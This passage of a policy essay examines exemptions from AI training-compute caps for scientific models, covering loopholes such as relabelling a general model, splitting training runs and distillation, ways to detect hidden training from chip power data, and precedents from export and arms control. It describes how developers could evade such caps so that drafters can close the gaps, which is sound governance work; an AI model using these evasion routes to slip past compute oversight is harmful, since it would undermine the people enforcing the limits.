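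Scientific data may well transfer less than these artificial data, which researchers chose because they seemed likely to help. *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* (2020) describes a more direct test, in which models trained first on amino-acid sequences and other non-language data, then learned English tasks. Structure in the first dataset did not guarantee good results, although one simple artificial dataset did about as well as a human language. There is also some evidence of transfer from language to proteins, though this is less relevant to whether a protein model could become a chatbot. In *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021), a model first trained on the Indian language Kannada averaged 60.4 on three protein tasks, compared with 48.5 for a model trained from scratch.

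The order of training also matters. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that small language models scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions requiring several steps if the first 1% of their training was an abstract task with a stack, a list in which the last item in is the first out. Mixing the same task into the text helped far less, and adding it at the end did nothing. An exempt model would become a general one in the same order, with science first and text second, so this result is a reason for some caution. The gain also hardly showed in perplexity, so inspectors who watched only that number would have missed it. But the researchers did not get the same gains when they replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item in is the first out.

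### What a genome model can learn from examples

A scientific model might also pick up general abilities without seeing any text. Language models can often work out a new task from a few examples in their input, with no further training. Some researchers thought this ability came from special features of human language. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the genome model Evo 2.

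Breslow and colleagues wrote 100 rules for changing a string of eight ones and zeros, such as reversing it or flipping every digit. They encoded the strings as DNA letters for Evo 2 and as randomly chosen digits for Qwen3, a family of language models. Each model was given up to 128 examples of a rule and asked to apply it to a new string. With 128 examples, the largest version of Evo 2 answered correctly more than 40% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did so almost 35% of the time. Both did better than a method that always guessed the most common answer. So a model trained on DNA can infer an unfamiliar rule and apply it, which is a modest general ability.

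The result is weak evidence about language or planning, because the strings were only eight symbols long and the tasks involved no words, facts about the world or sequences of actions. It also doesn't show that Evo 2 is more able than Qwen3. The layout may have suited a model trained only on long runs of a few letters, and Qwen3 easily learned to copy a string when the examples came in a more familiar format. Breslow and colleagues claim only that their finding proves the ability exists in Evo 2.

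The 7-billion-parameter version of the genome model did about as well as the 40-billion-parameter version. By the shortcut rule, the smaller version took about 10^23 FLOP to train and the larger one about 2.25 × 10^24, so 22 times as much compute barely improved the result on this test. Qwen3, by contrast, kept improving with size. This is only one test of one family of models, but it doesn't support the fear that a very large genome training run would produce a general system unnoticed.

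Inspectors could use the same method on a genome model, giving it puzzles written as DNA sequences because it cannot answer questions in English. If a larger exempt model suddenly did much better on these puzzles than its predecessors, inspectors would have good reason to look more closely before approving the next run.

### What the exempt compute saves

Suppose a developer trains a genome model with the full 10^25 FLOP that an exemption allows, and then trains it on text. In the experiments with artificial data, models learned 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as usual. If we round this up to a factor of two, the developer might save half of the text training.

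In a pessimistic case, the developer might reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) advise regulators to assume a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses one model to build another. They estimate a smaller saving for enlarging an existing model, 20–76%, or at most about fourfold. Most of their examples transfer knowledge between language models, which have far more in common than DNA and English do, so a factor of ten is probably much too high here.

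| Text training after the exempt run | Equivalent run on text alone, if transfer doubles its value | If transfer multiplies its value by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^22 | 10^23 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

If the developer may use only 10^23 FLOP on text, even a tenfold gain from transfer yields no more than an ordinary run at the general cap. With 10^24 FLOP on text, a twofold gain is enough to exceed what such a run yields. The limit on text therefore protects the cap better than a low ceiling on scientific training would.

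The exempt compute is also a poor bargain in this example. With a factor of two and 10^24 FLOP of text, the developer has spent about $20 million on a genome model to save $2 million in text training. A developer who cannot lawfully buy more text training might still pay that, but the experiments suggest that training on a few dollars' worth of brackets or grids would give the same benefit.

### Further training on text

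The most obvious way to convert a scientific model is to train it further on text. This is fairly easy with a genome model, which already takes sequences of letters as input. GraphCast takes grids of weather values, so a developer would first have to rebuild much of it.

The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could help keep an exempted model from becoming a general one. They wrote it for the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of these, so governments could not stop people from using them but could still limit how much further anyone trained them. The same reasoning applies to a large scientific model that anyone can download.

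The limit would be hard on scientists if it applied to every kind of data. A weather agency adding ten years of new satellite measurements to an existing model would have to stop after about $200,000 of computing, even if the model could still only forecast the weather. A drafter can avoid this by limiting only text and code. The ceiling of 10^22 FLOP suggested earlier for an exempt model's text would work, provided it applied to the model's whole life and not to each run. Even with tenfold transfer, that much text training is equivalent to only 10^23 FLOP. Teams that want a protein model to take requests in English could spend about $20,000 on text training, and beyond that they would have to use a separate chatbot.

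Limiting fine-tuning to a percentage of the original compute works badly here. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one run or several. They chose 15% because it is roughly the smallest increase in compute that clearly improves a language model's predictions, by about 2%. The rule makes sense near 10^26 FLOP, where they estimate that 15% costs more than $15 million, so hobbyists would not reach it. But 15% of an exempt 10^25 FLOP model is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the general cap. The EU's one-third rule for modified models would allow more than twice that amount. For a small model trained with 10^22 FLOP, 15% would cost about $3,000, so a student could exceed it during an ordinary project. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite research in which fine-tuning with 0.1–1% of the original compute greatly improved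 a language model, so staying below 15% does not guarantee that a model's capabilities have changed little.

The rule also needs a consequence for exceeding the text ceiling. The simplest is to remove the modified model's exemption and count all the compute in its history towards the general cap. A weather model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then be ten times over the cap, and nobody could lawfully train that version any further. This counts a FLOP spent on weather the same as a FLOP spent on text, although the model almost certainly learned less language from it. Discounting the non-text compute would be fairer, but nobody has measured how large the discount should be, and a developer can avoid the problem by staying under the ceiling.

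Honest researchers could still lose an exemption by accident. A graduate student might download an exempt protein model, train it on a large set of papers and learn only later that the modified copy no longer qualifies. Only that copy should lose the exemption, because otherwise one careless user could end it for everyone else who uses the original. Officials could also let researchers ask for a ruling before they start training.

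### Joining a scientific model to a language model

A developer can instead leave the scientific model as it is and train a small connection between it and a language model, as researchers did with ESM3 and Qwen3. This saves almost none of the compute needed for general ability, because the language model already has that ability and someone had to train it under the general rules. The combination gains skill in one science, which may matter for misuse, since a user could ask for a protein in plain English. But connecting the two models is a weak way to evade a cap on general systems.

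The remedy is to treat the joined system as a general model and add up the compute of its parts whenever the developer trains them together or trains a connection between them. A developer could not join the models this way if the scientific part had already used more compute than the general cap allows. Biologists would then lose the trained connection, which may give better answers than two models that only exchange messages. They could still let a chatbot call the scientific model as a separate tool, which seems enough for most purposes. If the threshold only triggers reporting, regulators don't need to forbid the connection.

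### Splitting one project into several runs

If a limit applies to each run, a developer can get around it by splitting training across several runs. An exemption that allowed 10^22 FLOP of text training per run would permit 10^24 FLOP after a hundred runs on the same model, which is as much text training as the general cap allows. The model could become general from the text alone, without any transfer from the scientific data.

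The draft by Scher and colleagues applies both its limits to each run separately, banning "any training run" above 10^24 FLOP and "any post-training run" above 10^23. A model already at the 10^24 cap could therefore gain almost 10^24 more FLOP through ten post-training runs of just under 10^23 each. Inspectors would have to approve each of these runs and could object to any of them, but the draft does not require them to add the runs together. Runs below 10^22 need no approval, but they would be slow because the draft keeps all but small groups of chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could connect without supervision, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

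Cumulative counting closes this gap. Officials keep a running total for each model, and each new run starts from the total of the model it builds on. The EU AI Act already refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. California's vetoed SB 1047 seems to have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was above the 10^26 threshold, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer could have started just below the threshold and trained past it without the extra compute being counted.

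A running total of compute would hardly affect most scientists who update a model regularly. WeatherNext 3 took perhaps 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If Google used a tenth of that on an update every year, the total would take about 26 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches for good settings, in which a laboratory trains many trial models and discards nearly all of them. Two hundred trials at 10^21 FLOP each come to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, even though the discarded models are not part of the final one. It would be fairer to count a run only if the final model inherits the run's parameters or learns from text or code that the run's model produced. Biologists who train on AlphaFold's predicted structures, as many do, would then not have to count AlphaFold's training, because those structures are neither text nor code. Laboratories would still need records of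 where their models came from. A small group that built on an old public model might not be able to find those records, so officials could accept a cautious estimate of the training compute based on the model's size and data.

### Relabelling a general model

A developer gains far more by getting a general model approved as a scientific one than by using any of these methods. Under a weather limit of 10^25 FLOP, the developer could use nearly all of the compute to train on language, about ten times what the general cap allows. Cumulative counting does not prevent this because the total is within the exempt limit, so prevention depends on the data inspections and ability tests described earlier.

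A single mislabelled model could also help produce many smaller ones that each appear to be within the cap. Developers often train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best students needed 60% less compute to match models trained in the ordinary way.

When officials discover a false label, the exemption should end for the model and for any model that inherited its parameters or was trained on text it generated. Some of those models will belong to scientists who believed the label. For example, a hospital might have spent a year adapting what it thought was a genome model. The hospital should have a chance to show that its version is narrow, but if the parameters came from a chatbot, it will probably fail and have to start again from a different model.

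## Counting AI training apart from scientific simulation

A compute rule can also cover work that trains no model. Conventional scientific simulation solves equations of physics or chemistry. It uses the same arithmetic operations as AI training and often runs on the same machines. A supercomputer that sustains 10^18 operations per second performs 10^23 in about 28 hours and 10^24 in under 12 days. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP applied to all computation, a laboratory could exceed it within two weeks by running simulations alone.

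### How fast the largest machines are

Five supercomputers now reach 10^18 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number as 64 binary digits. TOP500, which ranks these machines, gives their speeds on three tests in *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). One test solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Another is closer to real simulation, where chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The third, a mixed-precision test, uses shorter numbers for most of its calculations. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that the top ten machines were the same in November.

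| Machine | 64-bit speed | Simulation-like test | Mixed-precision test | Time to 10^24 at 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.20 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 7.9 × 10^18 | 5.3 days |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.81 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.67 × 10^19 | 6.4 days |
| Frontier (US) | 1.35 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 1.14 × 10^19 | 8.6 days |
| Aurora (US) | 1.01 × 10^18 | 5.6 × 10^15 | 1.16 × 10^19 | 11.4 days |
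| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.00 × 10^18 | No result | Not given | 11.6 days |

(Aurora is a machine at Argonne National Laboratory, unrelated to Microsoft's weather model.)

Many real simulations would take longer than the times in the last column. On the simulation-like test, LineShine runs at 1% of its 64-bit speed, so it would need about 53 days to reach 10^23 operations and 17 months to reach 10^24. It would still take just over five days to pass 10^22, where supervision begins in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

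### What separates simulation from training

Simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. Rounding errors matter much less in AI training, so developers use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which AI chips process far faster.

Chips also often communicate differently in training than in simulation. In a weather simulation, each chip typically handles one patch of the atmosphere and exchanges values mainly with the chips handling neighbouring patches. In training, many chips usually hold copies of the same model, work on different examples, and combine their corrections to the model before the next round.

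The most basic difference is that training changes the parameters of the model itself, while a simulation uses fixed equations to calculate how a physical state, such as the temperature and wind at each point, develops.

The difference in precision between AI training and simulation is fading. TOP500 noted a "growing emphasis on mixed-precision computing" in November 2025, and some scientists now do most of a calculation with short numbers and then correct the result. Laboratories are also buying chips designed for AI. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has a peak speed of 3.17 × 10^17 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10^19 in 8-bit, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. It is 63 times as fast in 8-bit, yet scientists will use it for simulations as well as AI. LineShine, by contrast, uses only conventional processors.

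The pattern of communication between chips is also an unreliable way to tell AI training from scientific simulation. Some simulations require every chip to exchange data with every other chip, and developers of large language models often split a model across chips that pass results to their neighbours.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests another approach, which is to check whether a program keeps rewriting a model's parameters in memory. It estimates that such a check is less than three years away. The check should help distinguish training from running a finished model, whose parameters stay fixed. But a simulation also rewrites large blocks of memory at every step, so inspectors would need to know whether the changing numbers were parameters or simulated quantities such as temperature.

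### Recognising training from outside

Researchers have tried to identify AI training without seeing an operator's code or data. Laboratories with secret or commercially valuable software would probably accept this more readily than a full inspection.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, the use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. It recognised training mainly by a brief dip in power use when the chip updated the model's parameters. However, the non-AI examples were short routines such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. A climate model combines many such routines, so the accuracy could be lower at a weather centre.

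In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used chips' built-in sensors to distinguish training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Their tests included some scientific computing, such as simulations of many interacting bodies.

Measurements of a whole building are less intrusive but less specific. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training rounds in simulated power data. Their method found at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. But they only compared training with the use of finished models. A weather simulation also repeats the same step thousands of times, so it may have a similar rhythm.

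*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy on records from an MIT computing cluster. These records included network and memory activity as well as power. The paper warns that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move. Gargiulo and Kulp's result suggests that this warning is too pessimistic for a sensor on each chip, but it may well be right for a meter that measures thousands of chips together.

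Even 98% accuracy would produce about 200 wrong labels a year at a centre that runs 10,000 jobs a year. Inspectors could investigate that many, but they should not treat one label as proof of a violation. These methods can help inspectors leave simulations alone, but they do not reveal what a model is learning, so an inspector who detects training still has to find out whether the model is a weather forecaster or a chatbot.

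### The order's threshold for computing clusters

The definition of AI in the Biden administration's 2023 order covered machine-based systems that make predictions for objectives set by people, which could arguably include an ordinary weather simulation. The order's model thresholds did not cover simulations because the thresholds applied only to models "trained" with a given amount of computing power, though the order did not define training.

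Under a separate hardware threshold, owners had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". The last three words could refer to the machine's speed in the number formats used for training, whatever its owner does with it. They could also refer to the machine's purpose, which would exclude a machine used only for simulation. The first reading seems better, because the theoretical maximum depends on the hardware, and an owner can quickly change what a machine is used for.

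A cluster would need about 101,000 H100 chips to reach this threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. Lux is at one-fifth of the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic and two-fifths in 4-bit. El Capitan is harder to place because its theoretical maximum is higher than its result on the mixed-precision test, which was about one-sixth of the threshold.

### The draft treaty's definitions

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradients or other methods of search or learning. They explain "parameters" in terms of neural networks, so a conventional simulation of any size is not a training run. Their definition of AI is much wider, and they concede it may be too broad.

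Their draft also has a rule for comparing number formats. Officials count either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The draft does not give a conversion rate. If the rate is proportional to the number of bits, as in the draft's measure of chip speed, a 32-bit operation counts as two and a 64-bit operation as four, but an 8-bit operation still counts as one.

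This prevents developers from lowering their total by using shorter numbers, but it disadvantages scientists who need more precision. Suppose a chemistry laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit arithmetic. Its total becomes 1.2 × 10^24, above the cap. A chatbot developer who performs the same number of operations in 8-bit arithmetic stays below it.

For hardware, the draft uses total processing performance, a measure that US export rules also apply to AI chips:

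total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,840. The same formula gives the following scores for two very different supercomputers at their theoretical peaks:

- LineShine, in 64-bit arithmetic: 2.736 million × 64 ≈ 1.75 × 10^8, or about 11,000 H100s
- Lux, in 8-bit arithmetic: 20 million × 8 = 1.6 × 10^8, or about 10,000 H100s

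LineShine, which has no AI accelerators, scores slightly higher than a machine built for AI. The measure is useful for deciding which machines are powerful enough to watch, but it cannot show whether they are running simulations or training models.

The draft by Scher and colleagues covers both AI and scientific machines, so it doesn't have to separate them. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility and be monitored, and their list of examples includes "every supercomputer". They argue that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The rule would also cover three servers with eight H100s each in the same building, so it would apply to many university departments.

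A covered machine may still run simulations of any size. Monitoring is meant to confirm that it does only non-AI work or permitted AI work. A drafter should likewise write separate definitions, a broad one for the machines to monitor and a narrow one for the operations that count towards the cap.

### Weather data assimilation

Data assimilation is the process that produces a forecast's starting point. In one common method, software searches for the starting state that minimises this total:

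mismatch with the previous forecast + mismatch with new observations

The software weights each mismatch by how reliable the forecast or observation is. It runs the weather model forward from a trial state, works backwards to find how each starting value affected the total weighted mismatch, adjusts those values and repeats.

Data assimilation closely resembles training because both use gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the error. But data assimilation adjusts estimates of temperature, wind and other properties of the air while the model stays the same, and those estimates are out of date within hours. It should therefore not count as training, even if the forecasting model is a neural network, provided the model's parameters stay fixed. Inspectors might still mistake it for training, because both involve repeated forward and backward calculations.

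### Climate models with learned parts

NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, solves physics equations for large-scale movements of air and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. The developers trained the network while it was connected to the equation solver, so some of the operations in each training step went into solving the equations.

A drafter could subtract the physics operations, but inspectors would then have to divide every training step into physics and learning. Counting every operation between one parameter update and the next is simpler. This slightly overstates the computation used for learning, but the developer can calculate the total from its logs. Training ends once the parameters are fixed, so scientists could then simulate a thousand years of climate without adding to the count.

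The same rule should apply to a robot or software agent that learns by practising in a simulated world. The draft treaty's definition of training includes this kind of trial-and-error learning. Exempting the simulated part would be risky, because practice in varied simulated worlds could teach a system general skills.

### Simulations that produce training data

Chemists often run simulations to create data for a model, such as the half a billion DFT calculations behind Meta's UMA. If each calculation took a single processor core an hour at 10^10 operations per second, the total would be:

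(5 × 10^8) × 3,600 × 10^10 ≈ 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

That is nearly twice the compute for pre-training UMA, and the true figure could be much higher because many such calculations take longer.

Counting the computation used for scientific simulations toward a model's training total would be a mistake, though the EU AI Act's recital on synthetic data could be read as including it. Many developers can train on the same simulated data, and each would have to add the same operations to its total. A developer who downloads the ERA5 weather archive also has no practical way to find out how much computation went into it. The rule suggested earlier would exclude these simulations, because it counts the production of data only when the data is text or code generated by another model.

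### Tuning the constants of a physics model

Physics models contain constants that scientists cannot measure exactly, such as how fast ice crystals fall through a cloud. Researchers adjust these constants until the simulation matches observations, and some now use gradients to do it. The definition by Scher and colleagues probably excludes this tuning because the constants are not part of a neural network. A looser definition, such as "any process that optimises a model using data", would include it.

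Tuning a simulation can take a lot of computation even when it sets very few parameters. A thousand trial simulations of 10^20 FLOP each would use 10^23 FLOP to set perhaps 50 parameters, far too few to hold a language or any other general skill. A rule could exclude models with fewer than, say, a million adjustable parameters. GraphCast, with 36.7 million, would still count. The limit should apply to the whole model, because developers can fine-tune a large language model by changing only a small fraction of its parameters.

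| Activity | What changes | Count towards a training cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional simulation | The physical state | No |
| Data assimilation | The estimated starting state | No |
| Training a hybrid such as NeuralGCM | The neural network's parameters | Yes, including the physics in each training step |
| Running a finished hybrid | The physical state | No |
| Simulating data for later training | The dataset | No |
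| Tuning a few physical constants | The constants | No, below a limit on the model's total size |

### What inclusion would mean for public laboratories

The US Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. TechRadar counts 297 projects in its first year. President Biden's 2023 order, which set the compute thresholds, had already told the department to use its computers to build foundation models for science, according to Taylor (2023) in the American Institute of Physics news report *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms*.

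Lux, the programme's first dedicated supercomputer, is one of two machines that the chip maker AMD is developing under a $1 billion deal with the department (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). One Genesis project on Lux produces custom models for materials such as 3D-printed alloys. Another forecasts river flows and temperatures to help power stations plan. A third uses AI agents to design fusion plants, and would need a closer look under a tool-only regime because agents can plan and carry out tasks.

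Lux performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% of its 8-bit peak, so it would reach 10^22 FLOP in 21 minutes and 10^24 in about 35 hours. If the draft treaty counted simulation as well as training, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve much of the laboratory's ordinary work.

Some of the work on public machines is also secret. The United States built El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and it would not show Chinese inspectors the simulation code. If only training counts, inspectors do not need to read the code, but they still need some assurance that the secret work is not a training run. Sensors that measure power are a promising way to check this, though a weapons laboratory might worry about what else they reveal.

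An exemption for all computing at public laboratories would be too broad. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Lux supercomputer provides 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server running for an hour). About half support the Genesis Mission, and the rest are available to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. AMD could use its share to train a commercial language model.

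Lux could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in days, even though the two largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have roughly 200 times its capacity between them. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that the combined capacity of those two centres is about 2.1 million H100s.

### Separate machines or monitored shared ones

The draft treaty asks governments to avoid housing AI chips alongside other major computer hardware, because mixing them makes monitoring harder. Scher and colleagues compare this with START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which did not allow long-range missiles to share sites with space-launch facilities. They acknowledge that separation is not strictly necessary and may cause more inconvenience than it prevents.

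Running AI training and scientific simulation on separate machines would let inspectors concentrate on the ones used for AI, but they could not ignore the others. LineShine reached 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second on the mixed-precision test without AI accelerators. At that speed, it would perform 10^24 operations in about 35 hours. Real training would probably be slower, but it could still exceed the cap within weeks.

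Separation is also expensive, because a laboratory would need two machines. Scientists who combine physics with neural networks would have to move data between them or get special permission to use one for both. Buying a second machine may be difficult now. Only 27 new systems joined the November 2026 list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and Tom's Hardware attributes this to demand from AI data centres.

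On a shared machine, scheduling software already records who runs each job, on how many chips and for how long. An operator could falsify these records, so inspectors could compare them with readings from their own sensors. The laboratory could also reserve certain servers for training. Any sign of training elsewhere would then justify an investigation, and inspectors would not need to know what each simulation was about. Gargiulo and Kulp caution that external sensors require physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site, so this would also be costly.

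For most public laboratories, a monitored shared machine seems better because it preserves hybrid research and avoids buying duplicate equipment. Classified weapons simulation is the main exception. A government could keep that work on a separate machine, ban all training there and allow only sensors that both sides have examined beforehand.

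## Research and end-use exemptions in export and arms control

Governments exempted research from controls on dangerous technology long before anyone proposed a compute cap. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, and arms-control treaties ban some weapons outright, but both make exceptions for science. An exemption can depend on whether researchers publish their results, what the work is for, who does it, or how much material they use. Governments have used all four approaches for decades, with some serious failures.

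### Exemptions for published research

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export rules that cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to make or use a controlled item. Section 734.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) exempts technology and software that come out of fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. Applied work that meets these conditions also qualifies, such as a university team's design for a better engine.

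The exemption still applies if a sponsor checks a paper for its own trade secrets or delays it briefly to protect a patent. It covers only what the research produces, so a controlled program that a company lends to a laboratory stays controlled. If the laboratory later decides to keep a result secret, that result comes under the export rules. Section 734.7 separately exempts anything already published, including files posted on a public website.

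An outsider can read the sponsor's contract and eventually see whether a paper appeared, but until then the exemption rests on the researchers' stated intention to publish. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. If a compute exemption worked this way, a developer could promise to publish and then train for a year before anyone could tell whether it would keep the promise.

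Most disputes over the exemption for university research have been about restrictions on the work. The separate US rules on weapons technology define exempt research similarly, according to Oklahoma State University's summary for its staff. University research loses the exemption if the researchers accept limits on publication, or if government funding comes with specific controls on who may see the results. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project. Much of the work looked like ordinary university research, but the contract restricted it. Roth was sentenced to four years in prison.

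### Exemptions for a purpose

Forty-two countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists exempt "basic scientific research" from controls on technology. To qualify, the work must aim mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts and be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". EU Regulation 2021/821 uses the same definition.

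The European exemption excludes research with a practical aim even if the team publishes everything, so it is narrower than the American exemption for a team that trains a weather model to improve flood warnings. It is wider for a team that studies turbulence out of curiosity, which qualifies without publishing anything.

The test is hard to apply because most scientists have both kinds of aim. By 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and got the licence in 2012, then went to court, arguing that the work was basic research. A district court sided with the government in 2013, partly because finding out how the virus could become airborne was a practical aim. An appeals court set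 that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the work was basic research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban also depends on purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement, but governments can disagree about what each covers. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died, most from the aerosol. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. The Convention's members did not rule on the question until 2021, when they decided by a divided vote that using such chemicals in aerosol form does not count as law enforcement.

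### The CIRUS reactor

The best-known failure of an exemption for peaceful research involved a nuclear reactor near Mumbai. Canada agreed in 1956 to help India build it, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed, so it was named CIRUS (Canada India Reactor, US). India promised both countries that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The agreements did not provide for inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency did not yet exist.

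The CIRUS research reactor started up in 1960. A research reactor of its size produces roughly 9 kilograms of plutonium in a year of steady operation. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with about 6 kilograms of plutonium from CIRUS.

India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. This claim was more plausible in 1974 than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosions for digging and mining. Canada had told India in 1971 that it would regard any such explosion as a breach, but India did not accept that reading. Canada suspended its nuclear help within days of the test, and the main exporting countries soon formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists behind the test, said the device had been a bomb.

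The supplier countries had agreed on the word "peaceful" but not on what it excluded, and they had set no limit on how much plutonium India could separate and keep. A limit would have been easier to enforce than a definition, although India also wanted plutonium for reactor research and would probably have argued for a high one.

The word "scientific" could cause the same problem in a compute exemption. A government might train a large system on scientific papers, call it a research instrument and sincerely believe it qualified for the exemption. The EU AI Act's exclusion for models made solely for research has the same weakness.

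### Exemptions for trusted users

Officials can also run end-user checks, which cover whether the buyer is who it claims to be and has any military connections, and end-use checks, which cover what the buyer does with the item. They may do both on paper before approving an export, and may visit the site afterwards.

Officials rarely visit buyers to check how they use exported goods. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2004 that the Commerce Department had completed such visits for about 6% of the licences it approved for dual-use exports to countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. It also found that visiting officials frequently did not check whether the licence conditions were being met and often lacked the technical training to do so, and that China limited their access. These figures are old, but a visit still shows only what is happening that day, so an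 inspector who sees a computer running climate simulations cannot rule out that it will be used to train a chatbot a week later.

Under a policy BIS adopted in 2022, if a host government blocks an on-site check of a company for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it can move the company to a list with much tougher licensing requirements. An exemption from a compute cap could similarly lapse when a developer or its government refuses an inspection.

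A validated end user is a buyer that officials approve in advance, so exporters do not need a licence for each shipment. BIS started the validated end-user programme for China in 2007. Within months, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, argued that two of the first five approved companies had links to China's military industry.

In January 2025 BIS published a much more demanding version for data centres as part of a rule on AI chips and models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required approved companies to report their chips twice a year, open their records to on-site review and have an outside assessor certify their security every year. Some applicants also had to explain how they could show that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Even an approved company based in the United States or one of 18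 close partners could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside that group, and at most 7% in any single country outside it.

A more recent exemption was far cruder. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order applied to every foreign person, although it relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Officials can act quickly when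 they exempt users by name, but a laboratory left off the list has no published criteria for qualifying.

### Limits on quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds limits on quantity for the most dangerous chemicals with little peaceful use, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. A country may make or keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only within these amounts:

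| Who holds or makes the chemicals | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | National declarations |
| One main small-scale facility | Within the national total; reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each | Declared and inspected |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kilograms a year | Declared and inspected |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kilograms a year each | Declared and inspected |
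| Laboratories doing research, medical or pharmaceutical work | Under 100 grams a year each | No international declaration or inspection |

The Convention's limits rise a hundredfold at each step, from 100 grams to 10 kilograms to 1 tonne, and the duties rise with them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has a hundredfold gap between its thresholds, allowing training without oversight below 10^22 FLOP and banning it above 10^24. But the Convention applies its limits even to exempt uses, so a laboratory with a legitimate reason to make sarin still may not make a tonne of it.

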